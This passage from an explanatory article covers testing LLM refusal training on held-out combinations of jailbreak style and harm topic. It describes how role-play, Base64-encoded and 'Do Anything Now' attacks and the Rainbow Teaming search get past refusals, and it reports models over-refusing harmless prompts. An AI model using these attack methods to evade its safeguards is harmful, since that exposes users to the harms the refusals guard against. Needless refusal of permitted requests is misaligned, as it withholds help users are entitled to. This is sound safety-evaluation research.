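# Testing refusals on unseen combinations of attack style and harm topic

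## What is a grid of attack styles and harm topics?

A grid of attack styles and harm topics sorts the prompts in a safety test for language models. Each row holds requests worded in one way, such as a scene in a story, and each column holds requests for one kind of harm, such as fraud. Developers cannot train a model on every harmful request someone might send, so much of its safety depends on how far its refusals extend beyond its training examples. Researchers can use the grid to measure this by training the model to refuse requests in some boxes and testing it on the others.

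### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining doesn't reliably teach it to refuse harmful requests, so developers add refusal training, a further round of training (fine-tuning) on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, analyzed a public set of such answers and found that most contain a stock refusal phrase and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Refusal training can work with few examples. After Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions, it complied with only 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a list of bluntly worded harmful requests.

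On four benchmarks in the style of jailbreaks, the same model's failure rate averaged 21%. A jailbreak is a prompt rewritten to get past refusal training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it using two prompts, a request P that the model should refuse and a modified prompt P′ that the attacker uses to try to get an on-topic answer to P. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harmful intent is the same in both, and a well-trained model would refuse P′ as it refuses P. Jailbreaks are often used by red teams, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as groups of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities. They remain a concern for the best models too. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI launched a ranking of four leading models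 by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

The benchmarks behind the 2% and 21% figures differ in both what is requested and how the requests are worded, and an average over each benchmark cannot separate the two effects. The model may have handled disguised requests poorly, or the harder benchmarks may have included harms that its 256 examples barely covered.

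### What a request asks for and how it asks

The remedy is to record both the harm topic and the attack style of every prompt. The harm topic is the kind of harm a request would serve if the model answered it. The attack style is how someone words or frames the request to get past refusal. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) distinguish "what" harmful behaviour an attack draws out from "how" it does so, and they note that one topic can go with many styles and one style with many topics. They write the full set of combinations as a product, 𝓑 = 𝓒 × 𝓢, where 𝓒 is the set of topics and 𝓢 is the set of styles, so five topics and four styles make twenty combinations.

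Three attack styles and three harm topics are enough for a working example. The plain row contains direct requests with no disguise. It is a style only in a loose sense, and is included for comparison. The entries describe the prompts rather than quote them.

| | Fraud | Weapons | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | A direct request for help in cheating someone out of money | A direct request for help in making an illegal weapon | A direct request for help in hurting oneself |
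| **Role-play** | The fraud request as a line for a character in a story | The weapons request as a line for a character in a story | The self-harm request as a line for a character in a story |
| **Encoded** | The fraud request written in a code such as Base64 | The weapons request written in such a code | The self-harm request written in such a code |

Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It looks like gibberish to most people, but any computer can turn it back into text.

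A cell is the set of prompts that combine one attack style with one harm topic. The cell for role-played weapons requests might contain two hundred prompts, with different characters and different weapons. Holding out that cell means training on the other eight and testing on the one left out. Holding out the role-play row means training on no role-play prompts and testing on all three role-play cells. Holding out the weapons column means training on no weapons requests, in any attack style, and testing on those.

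### Two error rates for every cell

A model can go wrong in a cell by giving a harmful answer. The unsafe-response rate counts how often this happens. For style *s* and topic *t*,

U(*s*, *t*) = (harmful answers to the cell's prompts) ÷ (all scored answers to the cell's prompts).

If 30 of 200 role-played weapons requests get a harmful answer, U is 0.15. Most papers call U the attack success rate when the prompts are attacks.

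The fraction is less reliable than it looks because it depends on who judges the answers and by what rule. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) had the same 100 answers judged by GPT-4, which found 66% unsafe, the safety classifier Llama Guard, which found 77%, and human annotators, who found 70%. GPT-4 looked for unsafe content of any sort, whereas Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the prompt's own category. In a grid, the choice of rule affects what a cell means. If a fraud prompt drew a hateful rant, the answer would count against the model under a general rule, but a researcher would learn nothing about fraud from it.

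A model can also wrongly refuse a harmless request, which is called a false refusal. Kim and Kim give the example of a question about how to blow up a balloon. A model trained on the usual two-part refusals declined to answer, apparently because the question resembles one about blowing up a house. The same model answered only 39% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark of innocent requests that sound dangerous. When Kim and Kim removed the stock phrase from the training answers and kept the rationale, the figure rose to 71%. Harmful compliance stayed at 2% on AdvBench but rose from 2% to 6% on another list of harmful requests.

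A model that refuses often is not necessarily safe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to toxic ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (*r* = −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused about 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to about 12% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. Newer models also still refuse harmless prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models wrote refusals to at most 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts but to between 15% and 45% of those in a newer collection, FalseReject.

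A grid experiment on refusal training studies the model's own refusals, so researchers need to separate these from requests blocked by a provider's classifier. On another set of harmless prompts, *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that a separate classifier run by the provider stopped 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, and that the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A researcher who counted every blocked request would mostly be measuring the classifier.

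In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested several role-play attacks on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and every attack failed on every prompt. They took this, with other evidence, as a sign that Anthropic had trained the model against harmful role-play. But Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play wrapping. Judged only by its unsafe-response rate, the model would have seemed to handle the grid's whole role-play row correctly. Each harmful cell therefore needs harmless prompts in the same style beside it, such as a story character who asks how to bake bread.

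### Where such grids come from

Researchers first built these grids to find attacks. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a table of ten risk categories by ten attack styles and fills each cell with the most effective prompt it can find. The categories include fraud and scams, illegal weapons, and self-harm, and the styles include role play, slang, misspellings, and "authority manipulation". The table, which they call an archive, comes from MAP-Elites, an older search technique that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of only the best overall.

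In each round of the search, the program picks a random prompt from the archive and a destination cell, favoring cells where the attacks so far are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style. If the result is too similar to the original prompt, the program discards it. Otherwise, the program sends it to the model under attack, and a judge model compares the answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps whichever prompt led to the more harmful answer. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the hundred prompts in the archive succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against two less guarded models.

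Samvelyan and colleagues found fewer successful attacks when their method could only rewrite prompts within their own cell, so attack material evidently carries over from one cell to another. The cells are also not fully separate, since some categories overlap ("criminal planning" and "terrorism", for example) and no classifier checks that a rewritten prompt belongs in the cell where the program files it. When the researchers switched off the similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search began to reuse near-copies of strong prompts across the grid, so a grid with a hundred labeled cells can contain far fewer than a hundred kinds of attack.

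Samvelyan and colleagues also used their archives for refusal training. They generated fifteen archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts in twelve of them, and tested it on the remaining three. Attack success, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. However, every archive covers the same hundred cells, so the test used new prompts but combinations of style and topic that the model had already seen in training. Even in those cells, a fresh run of Rainbow Teaming against the retrained model reached 39%. Testing refusals on unseen combinations would have required withholding whole cells from all twelve training archives.

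Later work has kept the two axes. Wang and colleagues took fourteen risk categories from a newer version of Llama Guard, extended the list of styles, and trained several specialised attackers to cover the grid. Maple, Yucel and colleagues also treat hazards and attacks as separate dimensions in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026).

### Why untrained cells came under suspicion

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, which give reason to expect refusals to fail outside the trained cells. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt puts the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its safety training. Many role-play attacks do this with pages of rules about how a character must speak. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities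 that its safety training didn't cover. A harmful request that relies on one of those abilities can get a competent answer instead of a refusal.

Wei and colleagues' clearest case is Base64. GPT-4 had learned Base64 in pretraining, but its refusal training probably contained no harmful requests in it, since hardly anyone writes that way. They took 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in red-teaming. Asked plainly, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of them and Claude v1.3 to none. With the request in Base64 and an instruction to reply in Base64, the rates were 34% and 38%. Encoding only the request had much less effect (9% and 0%), so the encoded reply was an important part of the attack. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, stayed at 3% even under the full attack, but 91% of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers, mostly because it could not follow the code.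 A low rate of harmful answers in the encoded row can therefore mean either that a model has learned to refuse encoded requests or that it cannot understand them.

The Claude results fit the coverage account rather well. The attack style that Anthropic had apparently trained against did not work on Claude, but others did. The evidence is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because neither company had published its training data, so outsiders could not check what the refusal training had covered. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by the two explanations from 2023.

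Mismatched generalization gives a fairly clear prediction that the encoded row is at risk if refusal training included no encoded requests. Its prediction for a single missing cell is much less clear. Suppose a model's refusal training included role-played fraud and plain weapons requests, but no role-played weapons requests. If the model learned to recognize the request inside a story, and separately learned which requests concern weapons, the missing cell lies within what its training covered. If it instead learned role-played fraud and plain weapons requests as two separate kinds of prompt, the cell lies outside. Both models would do equally well on everything they had trained on, so only testing whether they refuse role-played weapons requests could tell them apart.

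## How does holding out a combination differ from holding out a row or a column?

Refusal training that leaves out role-played weapons requests may still include role-play with other topics, weapons requests in other styles, both, or neither. The test prompts are the same in all four cases, but the model has had different examples to learn from, so the same unsafe-response rate means different things.

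### Five ways to split a grid

*R* is the set of style–topic pairs that occur in refusal training. The type of split for a test cell (*s*, *t*) depends on whether style *s* appears in any pair in *R*, whether topic *t* does, and whether the pair (*s*, *t*) is in *R*. The last column of the table uses role-played weapons requests as the test cell.

| Split | Style in training? | Topic in training? | Pair in training? | Training cells in the three-by-three grid |
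|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Yes | Yes | Yes | All nine, minus some prompts from each |
| Combination holdout | Yes | Yes | No | The other eight |
| Attack-family holdout | No | Yes | No | The six without role-play |
| Harm-category holdout | Yes | No | No | The six without weapons |
| Double holdout | No | No | No | The four with neither |

The random split is standard in machine learning. Its test prompts may have new characters and new weapons, but they have no new pairing of attack style and harm topic. Samvelyan and colleagues used this kind of split to test their retrained Llama model.

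In the small grid, each attack family has one style, so an attack-family holdout removes one row. Published grids are larger. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defense against jailbreaks, applies each of 22 attacks from seven families to each of 1,120 harmful requests in 24 categories, for a total of 25,760 prompts including the plain requests. A researcher could therefore make any of the five splits from this set. An attack-family holdout would have to remove all the attacks in one family, such as the ciphers.

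A double holdout removes a row and a column from training, which is five cells in the small grid. Only the cell where they cross has both a style and a topic that are absent from the training data. The other four removed cells share a style or a topic with it. One model trained on the four cells that were not removed can therefore be tested in three ways: on role-played weapons requests as a double holdout, on the rest of the role-play row as an attack-family holdout, and on the rest of the weapons column as a harm-category holdout.

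Biologists already sort their tests this way for programs that predict links between pairs of things. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* covers links between diseases and microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes. Following a proposal by Park and Marcotte, it divides test pairs into those that share both parts with the training data, only the microRNA, only the disease, or neither. *SPRINT* compares five programs on Park and Marcotte's protein pairs. Performance fell when training had included only one protein of the pair, and fell further when it had included neither.

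For a language model, "absent from training" can only mean absent from the refusal training that the researcher controls. The model has read many stories in pretraining, and a released chat model has usually had refusal training from its developer. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that outsiders mostly don't know what is in a large model's training data, so they can't easily tell whether a test combination is new to the model.

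### What the model has to carry over

In the random split, the model only has to recognize variations of its training prompts. It might do this by memorizing the usual wording of weapons requests framed as role-play.

To pass the combination holdout as intended, the model has to find the request inside the story, as it does with fraud, and then respond as it would to a plain request for a weapon.

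The attack-family holdout removes story-based attacks from the training data. The model has been trained to refuse weapons requests, but no example has shown it a harmful request framed as a line for a character. It has to recognize a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, and Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalization predicts failures in this situation.

In the harm-category holdout, the model's refusal examples include requests embedded in stories, but none about weapons. To refuse an embedded request for help making an illegal weapon, the model must both find the request and classify it as harmful. It could rely on what it learned about weapons in pretraining, or on a general idea of harm learned from the fraud and self-harm examples. In the double holdout, it needs that general idea and must also apply it to a form of request it has never refused.

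### Compositional support

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, state a condition that separates the combination holdout from the other three holdouts. Their main example is a set of images that each contain two simple shapes, or sprites, with varying positions, sizes and colors. They call a problem compositional if the test data contain only components that occurred in training. Formally, for a training distribution P and a test distribution Q, they define compositional support as

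supp Pₖ = supp Qₖ for every component *k*,

where supp Pₖ is the set of values that component *k* takes in training. Read literally, the equation requires the same values on both sides, and a test on a single cell would fail because training has three styles and the test has one. The verbal version is looser and corresponds to supp Qₖ ⊆ supp Pₖ, meaning that every test value occurs in training. That is the version to use for a grid.

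In the combination holdout, role-play and weapons both occur in training, but never together. The random split also has every style and topic in training, and it tests no new combinations. The attack-family holdout leaves the tested style out of training, the harm-category holdout leaves out the topic, and the double holdout leaves out both. A model that adds one effect for style to another for topic therefore has no estimate for a row that is absent from training.

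Wiedemer and colleagues call a problem compositional only if every component value appears in training. If a value is missing, they call the problem interpolation when the gap is in the middle of a range and extrapolation when it is at the end. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, built image tests of each kind. In a composition test, a model might train on small hearts and large squares and then face small squares and large hearts. In an extrapolation test, it might train on small and medium objects and then face large ones. Attack styles have no natural order, so no style lies between role-play and Base64. Holding out a whole row or column is closer to extrapolation, since the model has to go beyond the styles or topics it trained on.

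Compositional support makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it. Wiedemer and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on every sprite, always next to one fixed partner, and it still failed on new pairs. Their proof that a model will generalize has two further requirements. The model must combine the parts by the same rule as the process that generated the data, and training must have "sufficient support", which roughly means that each part appears in enough different combinations to reveal what it contributes. If one sprite always covers another, more such images won't reveal the hidden one.

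The proof concerns smooth functions of continuous quantities, so it gives no guarantee about refusals. The hidden sprite still has a counterpart in the grid. If role-play occurred in training only with fraud, the examples would give the model little basis for separating the attack style from the harm topic.

### Counting what training lacks

Researchers can put numbers on these differences with set difference combinatorial coverage, a measure that Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed for comparing machine-learning data sets. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the formula. With *n* for the number of labels taken together, it is

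SDCCₙ = |testₙ ∖ trainₙ| ÷ |testₙ|.

Here testₙ is the set of all *n*-way combinations of labels that appear in the test data, and the numerator counts those that never appear in training. In the grid, a one-way combination is a single label such as role-play, and a two-way combination is a style paired with a topic. The value is 0 if training contained every combination in testₙ and 1 if it contained none of them, which is the reverse of what "coverage" suggests.

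Holding out only role-played weapons requests gives a one-way value of 0/2 = 0, because training contains both of the test's labels, and a two-way value of 1/1 = 1, because training lacks the test's only pair. Holding out the role-play row gives a test with four labels (role-play and the three topics). Training lacks only the role-play label, so the one-way value is 1/4, but it lacks all three pairs, so the two-way value is 3/3 = 1. Holding out the weapons column gives the same two values. The double holdout gives a one-way value of 2/2 = 1 and a two-way value of 1/1 = 1.

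The two-way value is therefore 1 for all four holdouts and distinguishes them only from the random split, where it is 0. The one-way value separates the combination holdout from the rest, but it can't distinguish a missing row from a missing column, so a researcher still has to say which label is absent. It also depends on which cells the test includes. If the test for the row holdout were restricted to role-played weapons requests, the one-way value would be 1/2 instead of 1/4.

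The measure seems to pick out harder examples. Cody and colleagues trained an image classifier on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 45 degrees. It got 49% right where the label combinations were familiar and 18% where at least one was new. But the measure records only whether something occurs in training, not how often. A researcher could hold out six of the nine cells, leaving each style with a single topic, and get the same values of 0 and 1 as when holding out one cell.

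### Keeping the parts alike while the combinations differ

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, take frequency into account. They built CFQ, a set of about 239,000 questions that a model must translate into database queries, and looked for the best way to split it into training and test sets. They call the parts of a question atoms and the ways of putting them together compounds. In their simplified example, a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and is then tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines familiar parts in a new way.

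They set two principles for a good split. Every atom in the test should occur in training, about as often as in the test, and the compounds should differ as much as possible. To measure both, they compare two frequency distributions with the Chernoff coefficient,

C_α(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of item *i* in training and in the test. The coefficient is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Atom divergence is 1 − C₀.₅ for the atoms, and compound divergence is 1 − C₀.₁ for the compounds. The lower exponent for compounds reflects the view that it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all than whether its frequency matches.

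A program then assigned questions one at a time to the training set or the test set. It kept atom divergence at or below 0.02 while making compound divergence as high as it could, which was about 0.7, compared with 0 for a random split. Three standard architectures all scored above 95% on the random split but averaged below 20% on the high-divergence splits.

The same calculation works for the grid if we treat the six labels as the atoms and the nine pairs as the compounds, and if every cell has the same number of prompts. The table adds a second combination holdout, the "diagonal", in which the researcher holds out plain fraud, role-played weapons and encoded self-harm together.

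| Split | Training cells | Test cells | One-way SDCC | Two-way SDCC | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combination holdout, one cell | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Combination holdout, diagonal | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack-family holdout | 6 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harm-category holdout | 6 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
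| Double holdout | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The single-cell holdout does surprisingly badly on Keysers and colleagues' first principle. Role-play and weapons each make up half of the labels in the test but only an eighth of those in training, so the coefficient is 2 × √(1/8 × 1/2) = 0.5. A missing row gives the same atom divergence, even though the single-cell holdout leaves every style and topic in training. If the model fails on that one cell, the cause may be the new pairing, or role-play and weapons may each be hard, and the test has no other cells to help separate these explanations. The diagonal holdout avoids this because each style and each topic makes up a third of the prompts in both training and test. It also uses the same numbers of training and test cells as a row holdout, which makes the two easier to compare.

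Combination holdouts can differ in difficulty even when every part appears in training. Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple operations, such as sorting and filtering, to strings of letters. Accuracy fell steadily as they increased the difference between training and test in each operation's position and neighbors. For a refusal experiment, this suggests reporting how many topics each style was paired with in training, as well as whether the style appeared.

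### Do the labels depend on the taxonomy?

Which of these definitions a test meets depends on how the evaluator draws the rows and columns. Suppose that refusal training includes fraud and self-harm requests written as lines for a character in a play, along with plain weapons requests. The test consists of weapons requests written as lines for a character in a video game. If plays and games count as separate styles, the game style is absent from training and the test is an attack-family holdout. If both count as role-play, the same test is a combination holdout, with the same prompts, model and unsafe-response rate, because role-play and weapons each occur in training but not together.

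If training had also included weapons requests in plays, the merger would have put the test inside a trained cell. A label that occurs in training still occurs there after a merger, so merging can make a test look more familiar but never less. Splitting has the opposite effect. If all prompts share one style and one topic, every test falls in a trained cell. Every test, including the random split, becomes a double holdout if each prompt counts as its own style and its own topic.

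Published taxonomies differ enough to affect which attacks a held-out family includes in practice. Maple and colleagues sort attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen narrower mechanisms, while *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports tests of a detector with one attack family at a time held out of both training and validation, but its four "families" are individual published attacks, such as PLeak and PromptFuzz. Maple and colleagues also classify each attack only by its dominant mechanism. An attack that wraps encoded text in a story could be classified as role-play and stay in training after a researcher removes the encoding family.

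What a held-out column removes also depends on how the harm topics are grouped. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reduces 19 prompt categories to 12, partly by merging sparse categories into larger ones, such as weapons into violence and self-harm into hate speech. With those columns, a researcher who held out hate speech would also remove self-harm, and one who held out only the weapons prompts would still have the other violence prompts in training.

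Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, offer some evidence that a held-out type is easier to detect when related types stay in training. They trained a classifier to detect jailbreak prompts and held out one of five types at a time. Three of the five belonged to a broader group, privilege escalation, so when one of these was held out, the other two stayed in training. The classifier caught 100%, 100% and 96% of those three types, 96% of character role-play, and 92% of ethical appeals, the type least like the others. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to the related types in training. But the gaps are small, and one of the three did no better than role-play. Many of the type labels also came from another classifier with an accuracy of a little over 80%, so some prompts of a held-out type may have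 stayed in training under the wrong label.

The same difficulty arises in other fields. In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) warn that holding out a protein is not enough if training includes another with a similar sequence, because a model can guess from the similar one. Pruthi and colleagues found that some "unseen" sequences of operations computed the same function as a sequence in training. Once they removed these overlaps, models trained only on final answers scored close to zero. They argue that a combination should count as new only if its function is new. Cody and colleagues' coverage measure also depended on the choice of labels. When they left out the one label that tracked rotation, coverage no longer correlated with the classifier's errors.

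The objection shows that a split is a combination holdout only relative to a taxonomy, but a comparison between two splits doesn't depend on what the groups of prompts are called. Suppose the test in both splits is role-played weapons requests. The combination holdout trains on eight cells, and the attack-family holdout trains on the same cells except for role-played fraud and role-played self-harm. If the two training sets are the same size and the model does better on the test after the combination holdout, the improvement comes from having those two groups of prompts in training. Likewise, comparing the combination holdout with the harm-category holdout measures what plain and encoded weapons requests contribute.

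The taxonomy affects how far the result extends. To conclude that a model can refuse requests in an unfamiliar attack style, a researcher should remove from training the broadest family that contains the style, so that no close relative is left. To conclude that it can combine a familiar style with a familiar topic, the researcher should divide both as finely as possible and check that every variety in the test cell also occurs in training. For example, if the test prompts use video-game characters, training prompts about other topics, such as fraud or self-harm, should use them too.

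## Can a model pass without combining anything?

A model can pass without combining what it learned about attack styles and harm topics. Every cell in the three-by-three grid contains harmful requests, so refusing is always correct, and a model that refuses everything would get an unsafe-response rate of zero on the held-out role-played weapons requests. So would a model that refuses whenever a prompt asks it to play a character, which it could have learned from role-played fraud, or one that refuses whenever a prompt mentions a weapon, which it could have learned from plain weapons requests.

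The combination holdout is more exposed to these shortcuts than the other holdouts because the model can use both role-play and words about weapons as cues. If the role-play row is held out, the model can't learn to refuse all role-play, but it can still react to words about weapons. If the weapons column is held out, only role-play remains as a cue. In a double holdout, both cues are gone and the only shortcut left is to refuse everything. A model may therefore do better on a combination holdout than on the others because it has more cues to use.

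### The shortcuts as truth tables

Suppose we describe each prompt only by its style (plain or attack) and its content (harmless or harmful). This gives four kinds of prompt, and a refusal rule assigns "refuse" or "answer" to each.

| Rule | Plain, harmless | Plain, harmful | Attack, harmless | Attack, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful content (correct) | Answer | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
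| Refuse everything | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refuse attack style | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refuse attack style or harmful content | Answer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

All four rules refuse harmful requests in attack style, so a test on those requests alone can't distinguish them. Of the 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for refusing or answering the four kinds of request, eight would pass. Also requiring the model to refuse plain harmful requests leaves four and rules out the pure style rule. Requiring it to answer ordinary harmless requests leaves two and rules out refusing everything. Most refusal training already includes both kinds of request, as Kim and Kim's did. The remaining rules are the correct one and one that refuses any request that is harmful or in attack style. They differ only on harmless requests in attack style.

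This table doesn't show whether a model is using the topic-word shortcut. If no harmless prompt mentions weapons, a rule that refuses every prompt containing words about weapons behaves like the correct rule. We have to divide the harmless prompts into those on ordinary topics and those on sensitive ones to detect the shortcut.

| Prompt | Example | Correct rule | Refuse weapon words | Refuse attack style or harmful content | Refuse harmful content, or weapon words in attack style |
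|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ordinary topic, harmless | How to bake bread | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Plain, sensitive topic, harmless | How a museum stores old rifles | Answer | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| Plain, harmful | How to make an illegal weapon | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Attack, ordinary topic, harmless | The bread question from a story character | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
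| Attack, sensitive topic, harmless | The museum question from a story character | Answer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Attack, harmful | The illegal-weapon question from a story character | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The plain museum question rules out the weapon-word rule, and the bread question in a story rules out the rule that refuses any attack style. The rule in the last column gives the right answer to both questions. It goes wrong only when an attack style and a weapon word occur together, so only the museum question in a story can rule it out. All three wrong rules fail that question, and the other two harmless questions help to show which rule the model is using.

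### Harmless counterparts in training and test

Harmless requests in the same attack style are therefore not enough. Each harmful cell also needs harmless counterparts on the same sensitive topic, and others that share both its style and its topic. A short calculation shows why the last kind matters most. Suppose a model's chance of refusing depends only on a prompt's style *s* and topic *t*, and call it q(*s*, *t*). In a cell with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the model correctly refuses a share q of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses the same share of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is

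½ q + ½ (1 − q) = ½,

whatever the value of q. A model that reacts only to the two labels can do no better than a coin toss.

The counterparts belong in both the training data and the test. If the training data leaves them out, the shortcuts fit it as well as the correct rule does. We also can't tell which rule the model learned unless the test includes them.

The one exception is that if a researcher holds out harmful role-played weapons requests, the harmless ones should stay out of training too. Otherwise, every training example that combines role-play and weapons would be answered, and the model might learn to answer any request that combines them. Training can still include harmless role-played questions about fraud and harmless plain questions about weapons.

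Some researchers already use such prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a test with two sets of harmless prompts, XSTest and a set of requests that look like jailbreaks. In *DACE* (2026), an attacker model rewrites harmless prompts during training until they resemble jailbreaks, to expose and reduce false refusals.

### What WildJailbreak's ablations found

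The jailbreak-like set in that test comes from WildJailbreak, a training collection of 262,000 prompts with responses, described in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024). It covers all four combinations of plain or attack style with harmful or harmless content. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories and as many plain harmless ones. The researchers then collected about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics from logs of real chatbot conversations, and a language model used these tactics to rewrite both harmful and harmless requests.

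"WildTeaming at Scale" fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary instructions, with refusals removed, plus 50,000 examples from each of the four parts of WildJailbreak. It then repeated the training with some parts left out. The plain columns below use XSTest and HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The attack columns use 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless new prompts, made in the same way as WildJailbreak.

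| Parts in training | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, attack | False refusals, plain | False refusals, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only, both styles | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Attack only, both contents | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Attack and harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
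| Plain only, both contents | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |

The model trained only on harmful requests gave harmful answers to 0.2% of attacks, the lowest rate of any model, so a test without harmless prompts would have ranked it first. But it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts in attack style, while its false refusals of plain prompts hardly rose. It behaved roughly as if it applied the rule "refuse attack style or harmful content" about half the time.

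The model trained only on harmful attacks seems to have relied on style even more. It gave harmful answers to 32.1% of plain requests, a higher rate than under attack. A model trained only on plain harmful requests gave harmful answers to just 5.0% of plain requests.

The harmful-only model also did worse on a set of "Do Anything Now" prompts from another source, in which a user tells the model to play a character without rules. It gave harmful answers to 36.7% of them, compared with 14.0% for the model trained on all four parts. A style shortcut learned from one set of attacks may not carry over to another. But the harmful-only model was trained on half as many safety examples, which could account for some of the difference.

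In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the number of examples at 2,400 and varied their content. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on harmful requests, on harmless requests that look harmful, or on an equal mixture of the two. Averaged over several benchmarks, training on harmful requests alone led to 2.1% unsafe answers and 56.5% false refusals. Harmless requests alone led to 27.4% unsafe answers and 18.1% false refusals, and the mixture led to 4.4% and 27.7%. The rate of false refusals therefore depends on the examples' content as well as their number.

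Counterparts seem to help mainly with prompts that resemble them. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on all of WildJailbreak, it refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but 48.7% of those in FalseReject and 47.9% in EvoRefuse, two harder collections. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, showed the same pattern.

### The same wrapping with different correct answers

Li and colleagues also give three pairs of questions in which the wrapping and the kind of risk are similar but the correct answers differ. In one pair, a user asks for a science-fiction story whose characters work out how to forge identity documents, and a player in a board game about historical trade asks how to use counterfeiting against a competitor. A rule triggered by fiction combined with forgery gives both questions the same answer, so it gets one wrong.

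However, the model's answers to the two questions are fairly similar. It offered help with the story and the game, marked the forgery or counterfeiting as risky, and declined to help with that part. It even warned the board-game player about legal consequences. Its answers in the other two pairs are also similar, and the benchmarks' judges accepted all six. A model that gave a cautious partial answer to every wrapped request might therefore pass on both questions in each pair, much as a model that refuses everything passes a test made only of harmful requests.

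The pairs don't show how often the model gets such cases right, since Li and colleagues chose them by hand from cases the judges had already accepted. One of the "harmless" questions is also doubtful. It asks where to place small trackers to follow someone's movements through an apartment complex, supposedly for a documentary, and the judge accepted an answer that withheld the locations. A pair can distinguish the rules only if its correct answers clearly differ, as they do for storing an old rifle and making an illegal weapon.

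### How far words alone can go

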